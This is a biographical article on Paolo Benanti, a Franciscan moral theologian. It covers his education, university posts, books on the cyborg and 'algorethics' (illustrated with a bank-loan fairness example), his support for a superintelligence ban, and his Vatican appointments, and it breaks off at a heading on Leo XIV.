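# Paolo Benanti: the education, books and advisory posts of a Franciscan ethicist of AI

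## From engineering studies to a university chair

Paolo Benanti, born in Rome in 1973, is an Italian Catholic priest, Franciscan friar and moral theologian who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence. He has advised the Vatican, the Italian government and the United Nations on the subject. *KI-Berater des Papstes*, a September 2026 report by the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, describes him as AI adviser to Pope Leo XIV.

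Benanti belongs to the Third Order Regular (TOR), one of several orders that look back to Francis of Assisi. Early in the 13th century, Francis founded the Friars Minor for men who gave up their property and preached. The "third order" began with lay people who wanted to follow him while keeping their homes and trades. Some of them later moved into communities and took vows of poverty, chastity and obedience, and in 1447 Pope Nicholas V united the Italian communities in a single order. "Regular" means living under a rule, *regula* in Latin. The press tends to blur the distinction between these orders. The Associated Press article *The Vatican's top expert on AI ethics is a friar* (2024) describes Benanti's order as one that Francis himself founded in the early 13th century, which fits the Friars Minor better. *Intelligenze artificiali e intelligenze incarnate*, in the Jesuit journal La Civiltà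 Cattolica, names the order correctly.

Benanti's academic field is moral theology, the branch of Catholic theology that studies how people ought to act. It includes medical ethics, sexual ethics and social questions, and Benanti came to technology through medical ethics. He trained at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome and taught there for most of his career. The Jesuits run the university, which began as a college they opened in 1551. A pontifical university grants degrees on the authority of the Holy See, which has founded or approved it. The degrees in theology are, in order, a baccalaureate, a licentiate (a specialised degree of about two years) and a doctorate.

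### Engineering in Rome

Benanti's *Curriculum vitae*, dated June 2022 and posted on the website of Italy's defence ministry, begins his education with a *liceo classico*, a secondary school centred on Latin and Greek, which he attended in Frascati, outside Rome, from 1988 to 1993. The next entry is the theology course he began at Assisi in 2001. The CV lists no education for the eight years in between, which is when he did the engineering studies mentioned in nearly every newspaper profile of him.

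Horowitz (2024), in the New York Times profile *The friar who became the Vatican's go-to guy on AI*, writes that a philosophy teacher at the school saw a future for Benanti in pondering the meaning of things. Benanti was more drawn to how things worked, and he went to Sapienza, a large public university in Rome, to study engineering. The Associated Press, which interviewed him in January 2024, reported that he left one year short of the degree. The agency cites no university record, so the figure probably comes from Benanti. Heuer (2025), in *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*, an interview for the magazine of the consultancy Roland Berger, describes him as "dropping out".

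The branch of engineering is less certain. Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics* gives it as mechanical engineering. The page accompanied a podcast with Benanti as the guest, so he may well have supplied the detail himself. The newspaper profiles mention only "engineering", as does Global Economic Summit's *Father Paolo Benanti*, a speaker biography that also names Sapienza. None of these accounts gives the year he enrolled. If he went straight from school, he had six years there. An Italian engineering degree at the time officially took five years and usually took longer, so it is quite believable that he left with a year to go.

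The "engineering background" that Benanti and his hosts often mention consists of several years of university study. He did not complete the degree and, as far as his CV shows, never worked as an engineer. The CV lists the qualifications he completed, so it omits these studies.

Benanti has described what he took from those years in different ways. Potterf (2024), in *Leadership Around Tech and Ethics*, an article for Seattle University, reports that he learned scientific and technical language. That fits his later work, part of which has been explaining technical terms to people who don't know them, including Pope Francis. He told Horowitz that machines had held a mystique for him, which he lost as he got further into engineering: "I simply broke the magic." He added that something was missing. AI has brought some of the magic back, in a darker form, because nobody can see how the systems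 reach their answers.

Benanti also drew on his engineering background when Heuer asked whether AI systems might be conscious. He replied that a Turing machine can solve only certain problems, and that proof of consciousness is not among them. A Turing machine is the mathematical model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, and Turing proved that there are questions no such machine can settle. But this result gives only weak support to a conclusion about AI consciousness, because whether a computer could *prove* that something is conscious is a separate matter from whether a computer could *be* conscious. People cannot prove their own consciousness to one another either. The argument is also based more on the theory of computation than on mechanical engineering. Benanti did not rely on it heavily. He called the question hypothetical for now, and thought the effects of AI on work,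 equality and access to energy and water far more pressing.

### The order and the theology degrees

In 1999, while visiting a Franciscan church at Massa Martana, in Umbria, Benanti realized, as he told Horowitz, that he wanted a holy place to keep asking questions about life. He entered the order later that year, and the Global Economic Summit biography also dates his life as a Franciscan from 1999. Candidates live with the friars for a trial period, then make temporary vows, and take their final vows only some years later. Benanti received the Franciscan habit in September 2001, took his final vows during the decade that followed, and became a priest in May 2009.

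The two years between Massa Martana and Assisi were therefore part of his formation as a friar, and they account for the last part of the gap in his CV. From 2001 to 2006 he took his first degree in theology at the Istituto Teologico di Assisi. Benanti names this institute, where he attended classes, while the Global Economic Summit biography lists the Lateran, another pontifical university in Rome, as a place where he studied philosophy and theology. Both are probably right, because the Assisi institute is academically attached to the Lateran, so a student can take all his courses in Assisi and still hold a Lateran degree.

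He then moved to the Gregorian for the licentiate in moral theology (2006–2008) and the doctorate (2009–2012). The Lucy Family Institute's *RISE AI Conference*, a University of Notre Dame speaker page, lists the same finishing dates. He told Potterf that the Gregorian was a "University of Nations", where people of many languages and church backgrounds learned from each other, and that this later helped him with problems that cross borders, including AI.

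The publication list in his CV shows his interest in technology growing during these years. The oldest item, from 2006, is an article on happiness and truth in Augustine's *Confessions* and in *Veritatis Splendor*, Pope John Paul II's letter on the foundations of Catholic morality. This was a typical subject for a young moral theologian. By 2010 he was publishing in an American bioethics journal on drugs and devices that enhance the brain, and his doctoral thesis dealt with the cyborg, a human whose body is partly machine.

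Currier (2025), a blog on copyright and technology, reproduces part of a May 2025 New York Times report in which Benanti recalls telling his doctoral advisers that he wanted to study cyborgs and human enhancement. By his own account, fifteen years later, they thought he was nuts. The thesis still won a prize for doctoral work in public and social ethics. The Lucy Family Institute calls it the Bellarmino-Vedovato prize, while the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab calls it the Vedovato Award and makes clear that the Gregorian, his own university, awards it.

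Benanti did part of his research at Georgetown, the Jesuit university in Washington. He told Potterf that the work he began there brought out the theme he has followed since, that machines seemed to be growing more human by the day while human beings were coming to think of themselves as machines. Potterf places this research before the doctorate, but the visits with known dates, for intensive bioethics courses at Georgetown's Kennedy Institute of Ethics, were in 2013 and 2014, after it. He may have gone more than once. His CV doesn't list Georgetown, which fits a short course better than a degree or a post.

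### Teaching at Assisi, Anagni and the Gregorian

The CV shows that Benanti began teaching on 4 October 2008, four years before he earned his doctorate, though Potterf has him starting after it. He had finished his licentiate a few months earlier, and he took up posts at both the institute in Assisi where he had studied and the Pontificio Collegio Leoniano, a seminary at Anagni, south-east of Rome. Under church law, a licentiate qualifies someone to teach in a seminary, while teaching in a university faculty requires a doctorate. He left both posts on 29 June 2018.

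Sources differ on when he joined the Gregorian. Benanti's CV gives 4 October 2009, while the Berkley Center's *Paolo Benanti*, a profile at Georgetown, gives 2008, as do the Lucy Family Institute and Heuer. The two American university pages share whole phrases and must derive from a common text, so they count as one source. The CV lists the three institutions separately and dates each to the day. It seems more likely that a biography took 2008, the year he began teaching, and applied it to his most famous employer. On either date, he taught at the Gregorian for some years while still writing his thesis there, presumably in a junior position.

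Benanti dated the same CV June 2022, but its newest publication is from 2018 and its latest change of post is from June 2018. It appears to be a 2018 document with a new date. It is still useful for his degrees and early teaching, which were settled by then, but it is of little use for what he did between 2018 and 2022.

The CV doesn't make his rank clear either, because it uses one standard phrase, roughly "teacher in a university or institute of higher education", for all three jobs. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab gives his title at the Gregorian as "Extraordinary Professor", which in Roman universities is a grade below "ordinary" or full professor, not a term of praise. The Berkley Center calls him a "lecturer" for the whole period, which is vaguer and perhaps only a loose translation.

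In early 2024, the Associated Press reported that Benanti was teaching moral theology and bioethics to students preparing for the priesthood. Horowitz also mentions a course titled "The Fall of Babel: The Challenges of Digital, Social Networks and Artificial Intelligence". By then reporters were seeking him out about his work for the Vatican and the government, but he still regarded himself as a professor first. He told Heuer, "My daily work is at the university, teaching and writing."

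### Luiss and Seattle

In 2025 Benanti left the Gregorian for Luiss Guido Carli, a private university in Rome best known for economics, law and political science. The Berkley Center and the Lucy Family Institute both date his departure to that year and list him as an associate professor at Luiss. *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tews, 2025), an interview published on 7 July, still introduces him as a teacher at the Gregorian. A South Bend Tribune report of 9 October, which Currier quotes, describes him as associate professor of the ethics of AI at Luiss. Unless Tews was working from an old biography, Benanti changed universities over the summer.

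In late 2026, some outdated online biographies still place Benanti at the Gregorian. The American pages are more reliable because they record both the end of that post and the start of the new one, and later pages agree with them. DLD's *Paolo Benanti*, from a technology conference in Munich where he spoke in 2026, and Festival Economia's *Paolo Benanti*, from an Italian economics festival the same year, both place him at Luiss. The festival's page still describes him as an adviser to Pope Francis, who died in April 2025, but its line about Luiss must have been updated, because an old biography could not have included that post.

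None of these pages gives a reason why Benanti left a post of some sixteen years for Luiss, though his earlier ties to the university make the appointment less surprising. Since 2020 he had been writing newspaper articles with Sebastiano Maffettone, a political philosopher who taught there. Adnkronos, an Italian news agency, also recorded him speaking at the ceremony that opened the university's 2024–25 academic year, where he appeared as head of a government commission, not as a member of staff. The move changed his audience. Assisi, Anagni and the Gregorian are all church institutions with many future priests among their students, while Luiss is secular and its graduates mostly go into business, law and public administration.

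His other current post is at Seattle University, a Jesuit institution near the headquarters of Amazon and Microsoft. He first went there in June 2023 to speak at a conference on ethics and technology. The university gave him its first "Excellence in Ethics" award for his work on the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles that the Vatican launched in 2020 with Microsoft among the first signatories. Microsoft also helped fund the award, which may matter to readers weighing Benanti's independence. Horowitz reports that Benanti says he receives no payment from Microsoft.

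He returned in late July 2024 for a month as Distinguished Visiting Professor. *The Future of AI* (Potterf, 2024) describes how he divided his time between the business and engineering faculties and meetings outside the university, including weekly visits to leadership teams at Microsoft. DLD now lists him as Distinguished Adjunct Faculty at Seattle, a title that normally means part-time teaching alongside a main job elsewhere, in his case at Luiss.

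## Books and public arguments

Benanti wrote about dying before he wrote about computers. His first book, *Vivere il morire* ("Living Dying", 2009), is a work of what he called biomedical anthropology, the study of what medicine assumes about human beings. His CV lists a 2008 article with the same subtitle, in which he calls the body the "sacrament of the person". In Catholic theology, a sacrament is a visible sign of something invisible, so the phrase suggests that a doctor who treats a body is treating the person and not something the person owns. The subtitle of a later article, on euthanasia and palliative care, contrasts the denial of a person's dignity with attempts to make death more human. All this is standard Catholic teaching, but Benanti went on to apply the question behind it to technology, asking what an implant, a drug or a piece of software implies about human beings.

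### The cyborg

Benanti told Tews that he chose the ethics of technology for his doctorate to merge the two sides of his life. The thesis came out in 2012 as *The Cyborg: corpo e corporeità nell'epoca del postumano* ("body and embodiment in the posthuman age"). "Posthuman" here refers to the idea that technology may change body and mind so much that "human" no longer describes the result. Benanti asks what happens to the human being when machines can be permanently implanted in the body, and how a moral theologian should judge such machines.

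Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg" in 1960, from "cybernetic organism". Benanti points out that somebody with a pacemaker might already qualify. He therefore treats the cyborg as a process that is already under way and that people mostly take part in without noticing.

His main target is a programme of the US National Science Foundation to combine nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Benanti reads the programme as describing a human being in layers. Proteins and neurotransmitters form the bottom layer, and engineers can treat them as tiny devices that exchange signals. Those signals produce moods and thoughts in the higher layers, so whoever controls the signals can adjust how a person feels and thinks. Benanti objects that this view reduces being alive to storing and processing information, which leaves no important difference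 between a living body and a computer.

He connects this picture with posthumanist thinkers, who in his account see the body as unfinished, faulty material for the will to reshape. He argues that enhancement of this kind denies the human instead of improving it, and offers a technical immortality in place of eternal life. It would also change medicine by turning the patient into a customer ordering improvements and the doctor into something between a technician and a salesman.

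Benanti's moral conclusion is surprisingly permissive. He holds that nobody may act on a human being in a way that denies or offends human dignity, but within that limit he leaves considerable room for judgement and accepts some kinds of enhancement as fully legitimate. He wants international governance of the technology, guided by principles of Catholic social teaching such as the common good and solidarity. He also warns that theologians who skip the question of what a human being is will end up reacting to engineers, trying to stop one device at a time.

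A surgeon cannot decide which implants to refuse by appealing to "dignity." Benanti's strongest objections are to a philosophy that treats the body as worthless, which many people who want a better memory would not share. He would probably answer that widespread use of the devices spreads the philosophy anyway, but that is a claim about how societies change, and theology cannot supply the evidence it needs.

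### From the brain to algorithms

While writing his thesis, Benanti published two short pieces in the American journal AJOB Neuroscience. One is about whether brain enhancement in young people meets a cultural need or counts as medicine. The other, *From Neuroskepticism to Neuroethics* (2010), is a two-page piece on the place of morality when neuroscience turns into technology. It seems to be a reply to a longer article in the same issue about neuroscience and national security. In 2014 he returned to the military uses of brain research in a book chapter whose title places ethics between "neuroskepticism" and "neurogullibility". The same year he and the philosopher Massimo Reichlin published *Il doping della mente* ("Doping the Mind"), on drugs that people take to think better.

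*Postumano, troppo postumano* (2017) takes its title from Nietzsche's *Human, All Too Human* and extends the subject of Benanti's thesis to neurotechnology. The title of his 2015 essay sums up the underlying worry, a move from a medicine of health to a medicine of lifestyles. He was also writing about laboratory-grown meat, including a book called *L'hamburger di Frankenstein* (2017).

In *La condizione tecno-umana* (2016) and *Homo Faber* (2018), Benanti describes human life as "techno-human", by which he means that people have always engaged with the world through tools. The German philosopher Arnold Gehlen had argued that people make tools to compensate for weakness, since they lack claws, fur and specialised organs. Benanti argues instead that people make tools because there is more to them than their biology can hold. He gives the example of a student who takes notes because memory cannot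 retain the whole lecture. Gehlen could have used the same example, with poor memory as the weakness. Still, the reversal lets Benanti call technology a gift and direct his criticism at the uses people make of it.

Benanti turned to algorithms gradually. In 2013 he spoke about democracy in the digital age to priests who serve as chaplains to parliaments. By 2015 he was publishing on big data and the limits of moral calculation, and in 2017 on the future of work alongside what he called *machina sapiens*. In *Oracoli* ("Oracles", 2018) he likens predictive algorithms to ancient oracles, which people consulted about the future and obeyed without learning the reasons. *Le macchine sapienti* ("The Knowing Machines", 2018) deals with decisions that people hand over to AI. He returned to this subject in *Human in the Loop* (2022), whose title is the engineers' term for a system in which a person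 can check or overrule the machine. The title reflects his view that somebody has to remain in a position to decide.

In the more ambitious *La grande invenzione* ("The Great Invention", 2021), Benanti argues that language is a technology, and follows it from cave paintings to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He developed the argument further in a 2023 speech to Jewish, Christian and Muslim representatives. In his account, words allow people to describe what is absent, and so to plan, make laws and lie. Printing then changed how Europeans thought, by getting them used to a world laid out in lines and measured in numbers, and computers are the next change of this kind. The argument is a good explanation of why a theologian should care about a text generator, and Benanti wrote the book before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable. His premise that language is a technology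 is more disputed than he allows, though. Many linguists, following Noam Chomsky, think the capacity for language is biological and was not invented.

His books since then have been about power. *Il crollo di Babele* ("The Fall of Babel", 2024) shares its title with the course he taught at the Gregorian. Benanti and Maffettone (2024) argue in *Noi e la macchina* ("The Machine and Us") that turning humanity's problems into numbers and equations does not solve them. In his latest book, which Laterza published and Italian newspapers reviewed in 2026, Benanti describes a form of rule in which data serve as money, algorithms serve as laws, and platforms steer people by predicting and persuading them. In his review, *L'eterna lotta tra etica e potere*, Maffettone sums up the book as the story of how the democratisation of information turned into the greatest concentration of power in history. Since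 Maffettone is Benanti's co-author, his review is more reliable on the book's argument than on its quality.

### Algorethics and the bank loan

"Algorethics" (*algoretica* in Italian) is Benanti's name for expressing ethical values in a form that a machine can compute with and act on. He used bank loans to explain the idea on a podcast of the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab. He argued that a machine that can grant or refuse someone a loan must take account of human values as well as execute code, so somebody must make those values computable.

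Suppose, for example, that a bank makes loans of €10,000. It earns €1,000 on each loan that the borrower repays and loses €4,000 on each default. A program estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. The bank breaks even at 80 per cent, because eight good borrowers in ten bring in €8,000 and the two bad ones cost €8,000. It therefore sets the program to accept applicants at 80 per cent or above and refuse the rest.

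The rule counts only the bank's profit, which is a value judgement even though the rule looks like plain arithmetic. The program will refuse an applicant with a 78 per cent chance of repaying because the bank would lose €100 on average, no matter how much the loan would help her.

Now suppose the directors also believe that a bank should not shut people out just because they have never borrowed before. The program can't apply that belief directly, so the directors have to restate it as something countable, such as a rule that the approval rate for first-time borrowers must be at least four-fifths of the rate for everyone else. If the program accepts 60 in every 100 experienced borrowers and only 30 in every 100 first-time borrowers, the bank must accept 48 under the new rule, which is 18 more. If those 18 each have a 75 per cent chance of repaying, each loan costs the bank €250 on average,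 and the fairer rule costs €4,500 for every 100 first-time applicants.

The program can apply the four-fifths rule, but it cannot justify that figure or judge whether €4,500 is worth paying. People made both choices and have to answer for them to the applicants. Benanti insists on this in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, an opinion article for the news site Transformer. He writes that responsibility stays with the developers, companies and governments that bring a system into existence, and that they may not hide behind its complexity.

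The word "algorethics" has since spread and become vaguer. ThinkND's *Algorethics* (2024), a University of Notre Dame page for a talk by Benanti, presents it as a field of study covering transparency, biased data and accountability. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that it meant "ethics for algorithms", as Rome Call's *Algorethics at the UN* (2023) records. In this wider sense, almost any work on AI ethics counts as algorethics. Benanti's original idea is narrower and easier to test, because one can check whether anyone has managed to write a particular value down for a machine.

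He contrasts algorethics with "algocracy", or rule by algorithms, a word social scientists were already using. In an algocracy, automated systems make the decisions about people's lives. The bank would be a small example if its staff could tell a refused applicant only that her score was too low. *Algorethics Meets Theology*, a Worldcrunch article by the rector of an online technology university, discusses the contrast and concludes that schools must teach students to use and build algorithms responsibly. Education would help, but the refused applicant has a more immediate need for a person who can look at her case and change the decision, which a bank might not provide even if its rule were fair.

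### Can anyone compute a value?

The loan example also shows what is hardest about algorethics. Under the new rule, the bank may accept a first-time borrower and refuse someone who has borrowed before, although both have a 76 per cent chance of repaying. The directors' rule satisfies one definition of fairness but violates another. Better programming will not remove the conflict, since researchers have proved that several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once except in special cases.

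In *The human condition in an algorithmized world*, Smuha (2022) draws on 20th-century Jewish thinkers to criticise the usual reliance on ethics as the main answer to AI's risks. One of her themes is alterity, the otherness of another person, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to write values down in advance. A rule sorts people by features they share, so it may miss a good reason that is particular to an applicant. Smuha criticises AI ethics in general, not Benanti's version of it.

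Zona-M's *Algorethics?* (2023), a blog post responding to an interview with Benanti, approves of the word but criticizes the media for blaming algorithms for too much. The criticism is fair, because if a bank turned away the poor for decades, a program that learns from its records will probably do the same, however carefully somebody wrote the code. Benanti made a similar point to the Associated Press in 2024, saying that choosing data that exclude people leads to exclusionary decisions.

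Benanti argues that numbers do not solve human problems, which is in tension with a plan to make values computable. His 2023 speech suggests how he would reconcile the two. He compared AI to a car and algorethics to guardrails, and said that knowing how the brakes work does not tell anyone where to drive. On this reading, algorethics keeps a system within limits, while people decide what it is for. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes algorethics more modest than it first seemed. At the bank, the difficult part was choosing four-fifths, and the directors had to do that before the program could compute anything.

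A company also pays no fine if it signs a statement of principles such as the Rome Call and then ignores it. Benanti largely concedes this weakness, since he now asks for binding treaties.

### Superintelligence and loss of control

In early 2024 Benanti told the Associated Press that AI was a problem of governance more than of use. He said regulation should keep AI compatible with democracy, which he called fragile, without stopping its development. A year later he was more alarmed. At an event in Rome in February 2025, he called open-source models "without any controls" the biggest problem of the moment because they could help people make biological weapons, according to Catholic News Agency's *Pope Francis’ AI adviser, experts raise concerns about artificial intelligence* (2025). Anybody can download and run open-source models. At the same event he said he wanted AI to be a "global resource"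 and regretted that most of the world had no access to it. These aims conflict, because open-source models are one of the main ways poorer countries can get AI without depending on a few American companies. Restricting them would strengthen the concentration of power that he attacks in his books.

Benanti went further in September 2025, when he helped draft an appeal to Pope Leo and world leaders, *Fraternity in the age of AI*. It came from a roundtable on AI at the World Meeting on Human Fraternity, which Religion News Service reported from the Vatican in *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025). The appeal says that nobody should develop superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and the public has clearly consented. It also calls for a treaty enforced by an independent body. *Our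 global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, a copy of the same appeal by Benanti, Bengio and colleagues, lists eighteen drafters, including Benanti as scientific coordinator, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the musician will.i.am.

Benanti also signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, issued by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text. The statement's two conditions for lifting the ban are nearly the same as those in the appeal. They also appear in Benanti's Transformer article, which follows the appeal almost point by point, including a right to live free of AI. The three documents are best read as statements of the same position.

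The article adds a religious argument. Benanti writes that human intelligence includes wisdom and moral reasoning that belong to the soul, and that no algorithm has them. One reader commented that nobody knows exactly what souls do, so a machine's lack of one cannot show what it will be unable to do. The objection is strong, but Benanti's case for a ban does not depend on the soul, since a system without one could still escape control.

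His argument is weaker when he says that AI can never have rights because they belong only to beings capable of duties and moral reflection. A newborn baby is capable of neither, yet the Catholic Church is among the firmest defenders of a baby's rights. He would do better to base those rights on being human, though he would then have to explain why only humans can have them. In the same reply, the reader also argued that while it is uncertain whether a machine can suffer, it would be wiser to err on the side of compassion.

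Benanti has clearly said that building uncontrollable systems is morally unacceptable. He has said less about extinction. Hardin's announcement mentions it among the dangers, but the one-sentence statement Benanti signed does not. In his own article, he worries more about people becoming redundant or becoming servants of their machines, and he does not estimate how likely any of these dangers is.

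By September 2026 Benanti was again emphasising people. In an interview with the German newspaper Welt am Sonntag, summarised by Kathpress, he said that someone who pays €1,000 or more for a phone owns the hardware but only licenses the software. The company can therefore dictate how the owner uses the phone, he said, and the owner has no influence at all. That is too strong, at least in Europe, where EU law has required Apple since 2024 to allow rival app stores on the iPhone. But the exception supports his larger point, because it took a law to make Apple change.

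He added that he fears "natural stupidity" more than artificial intelligence, and the people who control AI more than AI itself. Kathpress wrote in its subheading that he sees the greatest danger in regulation, which could wrongly suggest that he opposes it. He was complaining that democratic institutions are failing to keep up. His fear of people is consistent with his support for a ban on superintelligence, since people would have to decide to build it.

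In October 2026 Australia's ABC News reported Benanti's warning that the country's copyright changes risked a "new form of colonialism". Copyright law determines whether AI companies need permission from the writers and musicians whose work they use for training. Benanti had made a similar charge about labour in 2024, telling the Associated Press that underpaid workers in English-speaking former colonies were training the West's best AI tools, and that he did not want this period to be remembered as a time of extracting "cognitive resources" from the global South. The comparison with colonialism fits those workers better than it fits Australia, a rich country whose parliament can write its own copyright law.

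## Vatican appointments and what they involve

Benanti received five part-time Vatican appointments between 2018 and 2023, all under Pope Francis. Newspapers that quote him often call him the pope's AI adviser, but none of his known Vatican posts has that title.

| Date | Post | Term | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Corresponding member, Pontifical Academy for Life | Five years | Ended early, when he became an ordinary member |
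| 4 November 2019 | Councillor, Apostolic Penitentiary | Probably five years | No renewal known |
| 11 November 2019 | Consultor, Pontifical Council for Culture | Five years | The Council closed in 2022 |
| 12 February 2021 | Ordinary member, Pontifical Academy for Life | Five years | Term ran out in February 2026; no renewal known |
| 18 February 2023 | Consultor, Dicastery for Culture and Education | Five years | Due to run until February 2028 |

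### The Academy for Life

John Paul II founded the Pontifical Academy for Life in 1994 to study and defend human life and the dignity of the person. It began with medical questions such as abortion and euthanasia and took up AI much later. Its members meet once a year, join working groups and publish their research. They do not have to be Catholic, but they promise to promote the value of life in line with Church teaching.

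*Statutes of the Pontifical Academy for Life* (Francis, 2016) sets out different procedures for the two ranks Benanti has held. The Academy's governing council chooses corresponding members, who can serve at most three terms. The pope appoints up to seventy ordinary members and can renew their terms until they turn 80. Benanti became a corresponding member with a particular brief for AI in 2018, when Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia was president. Since the pope did not make that appointment, it would not normally appear in the Vatican's daily bulletin.

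The Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2021) names Benanti as an ordinary member of the Pontifical Academy for Life, along with three others, including the industrial engineer Maria Chiara Carrozza. Vatican News' *Pope names new members to Pontifical Academy for Life* confirms that he had been a corresponding member and carries a statement in which Paglia and the Academy's chancellor welcomed the new skills in technology that Benanti and Carrozza would bring.

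The Academy's statutes suspend any member who takes political office, at home or abroad. This rule did not obviously apply to Benanti when he became chair of an Italian government commission in January 2024, since he was leading a group of experts. The Associated Press still linked him to the Academy that month, though it called him a "consultant" when he was a full member.

Benanti's five-year term as a member of the Pontifical Academy for Life ended in February 2026. Two weeks later Leo XIV signed new statutes that keep the five-year renewable term. The Holy See Press Office's *Statuto della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026) gives the full text. No public notice of a second term for Benanti has been found. He may have been reappointed without much publicity, or he may have left, so describing him as a current member requires a source from after February 2026.

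### The Penitentiary and the Council for Culture

Biographies of Benanti date his appointment as a councillor of the Apostolic Penitentiary to 4 November 2019. The Penitentiary is a church tribunal that handles matters of conscience and holds no public trials. Its cases include a few offences so grave that the Holy See reserves the power to absolve them, such as a priest revealing what he heard in confession. Councillors are theologians and church lawyers who help with difficult cases. The work is confidential and has no evident connection with AI, so it is best understood as a job for a moral theologian.

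A week later Francis made him a consultor, or outside expert, of the Pontifical Council for Culture, whose task was to encourage dialogue between the Church and the cultures around it. The Holy See Press Office bulletin (2019) describes him as a lecturer in morality and bioethics. Another new consultor, the Dominican Eric Salobir, taught digital communication in Paris, so the Council may have wanted people who understood technology. *Mgr Tamás Tóth, General Secretary of HCBC was appointed consultor* (Hungarian Catholic Bishops' Conference, 2019), about a priest on the same list, gives the term as five years.

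The Council did not last that long, because in 2022 Francis reorganised the Curia, the Vatican's central administration. He merged the Council with the department for Catholic education to form the Dicastery for Culture and Education ("dicastery" is the Vatican's word for a department). The Holy See Press Office (2023) listed Benanti among the new consultors on 18 February 2023, and the Pontifical Gregorian University (2023) confirms that he was joining the merged dicastery. He therefore received a new appointment with its own five-year term. Some biographies still list the Council for Culture, which no longer exists.

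### What a consultor does

The pope appoints consultors, but they work for a particular department. *The Holy Father appoints new Consultors to the Dicastery* (2026), from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, explains that the Church looks for expertise, proven ability and prudence, and tries to draw people from many countries. The twelve people Leo appointed there in August 2026, who like Benanti have full-time jobs elsewhere, include an economist from Burkina Faso, the editor of an Italian journal and the chief executive of an investment company in Los Angeles.

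When a dicastery is preparing a document or settling a hard question, it can ask the consultors who know the subject. They usually answer in writing and may then discuss the matter with officials. The dicastery can use, change or leave out their advice. Benanti described much the same procedure to Heuer, saying that the Holy See comes with a specific question and the consultors write documents and have "some kind of dialogue".

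A consultor's influence is hard to trace because the opinions he gives normally stay private. In January 2025 Benanti's dicastery and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note comparing artificial and human intelligence. Asking him for an opinion would have been natural, but his place on the list of consultors doesn't show that he contributed to the note.

### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

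Benanti's role in the Rome Call is much more visible. The Call originated at the Academy for Life while he was a corresponding member, and the Vatican dates it to 28 February 2020. In a May 2026 interview with Decode39, *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown*, Benanti lists the Academy, Microsoft, IBM and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization as the first signatories. Italy's innovation minister also signed.

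The Call has six principles, with security and privacy counting as one:

- **Transparency:** people should be able to understand how an AI system works.
- **Inclusion:** the system should take everyone's needs into account.
- **Responsibility:** those who design and use it must answer for it.
- **Impartiality:** it should not create bias or act on it.
- **Reliability:** it should work dependably.
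- **Security and privacy:** it should be safe and protect its users' data.

These are sensible aims, but they leave most of the hard choices open. The bank in the earlier example could sign the Call and use either of its lending rules, since each is impartial by one definition of fairness.

Jewish and Muslim representatives joined in January 2023, and leaders of Asian religions followed at a meeting in Hiroshima in July 2024. Cisco signed the same year, and other later signatories include Qualcomm and Salesforce. Benanti told Heuer that the most interesting part was other faiths joining, because religions were putting old quarrels aside. He also saw a practical benefit, because religious schools teach tens of millions of students and religious bodies can wait much longer for results than a company that reports to investors every quarter.

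Signing is voluntary and the Call has no legal force. Benanti said it was not a "normative framework" and did not signify approval of anyone who signed. He hoped that companies would change their own procedures, for instance by making engineers take ethics classes. Such classes would have some value, but they are easier to organise than the withdrawal of a profitable product. In December 2024, by contrast, the government of Vatican City State issued binding AI guidelines for its own administration.

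The evidence supports calling Benanti one of the Call's founders and its best-known advocate, but not its sole author. Heuer's magazine describes the Call as "initiated in part" by him, and Heuer calls him its driving force. A photograph with the Associated Press profile shows him speaking at a Vatican news conference three days before the signing. The Call also uses his term "algorethics", and he later became scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation, which Francis set up to continue the project. Paglia, as president, signed the Call for the Academy.

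### "The pope's AI adviser"

The case for the title rests mainly on the January 2024 Associated Press profile, which one American broadcaster ran as *A Franciscan friar has the pope's ear on AI* (2024). Benanti told the agency that in his meetings with Francis he helped to "better clarify the more technical terms for the Holy Father". The agency added that his knowledge had been useful for a 2023 meeting between Francis and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. So he had some direct contact with the pope, though the agency didn't report how often they met.

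Benanti rejected the title when Heuer raised it. He blamed the media for the idea that he advised the pope, said "I'm only a consultant", and added that he was not someone who whispered in the pope's ear. Heuer published the interview in February 2025, but it seems to have taken place about a year earlier, around the time of the Associated Press interview. A note in it gives Francis's age as 86, and he turned 87 in December 2023, yet Benanti also mentions a message that Francis released in January 2024. Although these details don't quite agree, both suggest the earlier date, so Benanti probably wasn't backing away from the earlier story a year later.

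The two accounts are compatible, since Benanti could have explained machine learning to the pope on some occasions without having a standing job as his adviser. A consultor is an adviser in ordinary English, but "the pope's AI adviser" misleads because it suggests a single, personal post. Benanti was one of many experts whom the Vatican could consult. The bulletins of 2019 and 2021 identify him only by his teaching.

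There is also some evidence that Benanti influenced what Francis said. When Francis spoke to G7 leaders about AI in June 2024, he used several ideas that Benanti had already used. Heuer's magazine prints four pairs of quotations side by side. Two pairs, on human dignity and the meaning of the human person, are weak evidence, since any Catholic speech on technology might include these ideas. The other two are closer, because both men use the terms "techno-human condition" and "algorethics".

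Even these matches have other possible explanations. The American scholars Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz had published the book *The Techno-Human Condition* in 2011, and Francis had been using "algorethics" since 2020. Francis also used the word to mean principles that people from different cultures can share, whereas Benanti uses it to mean computable values. Benanti's ideas quite likely reached the speech, directly or through the Rome Call, but the resemblance does not show that he drafted it.

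### Under Leo XIV

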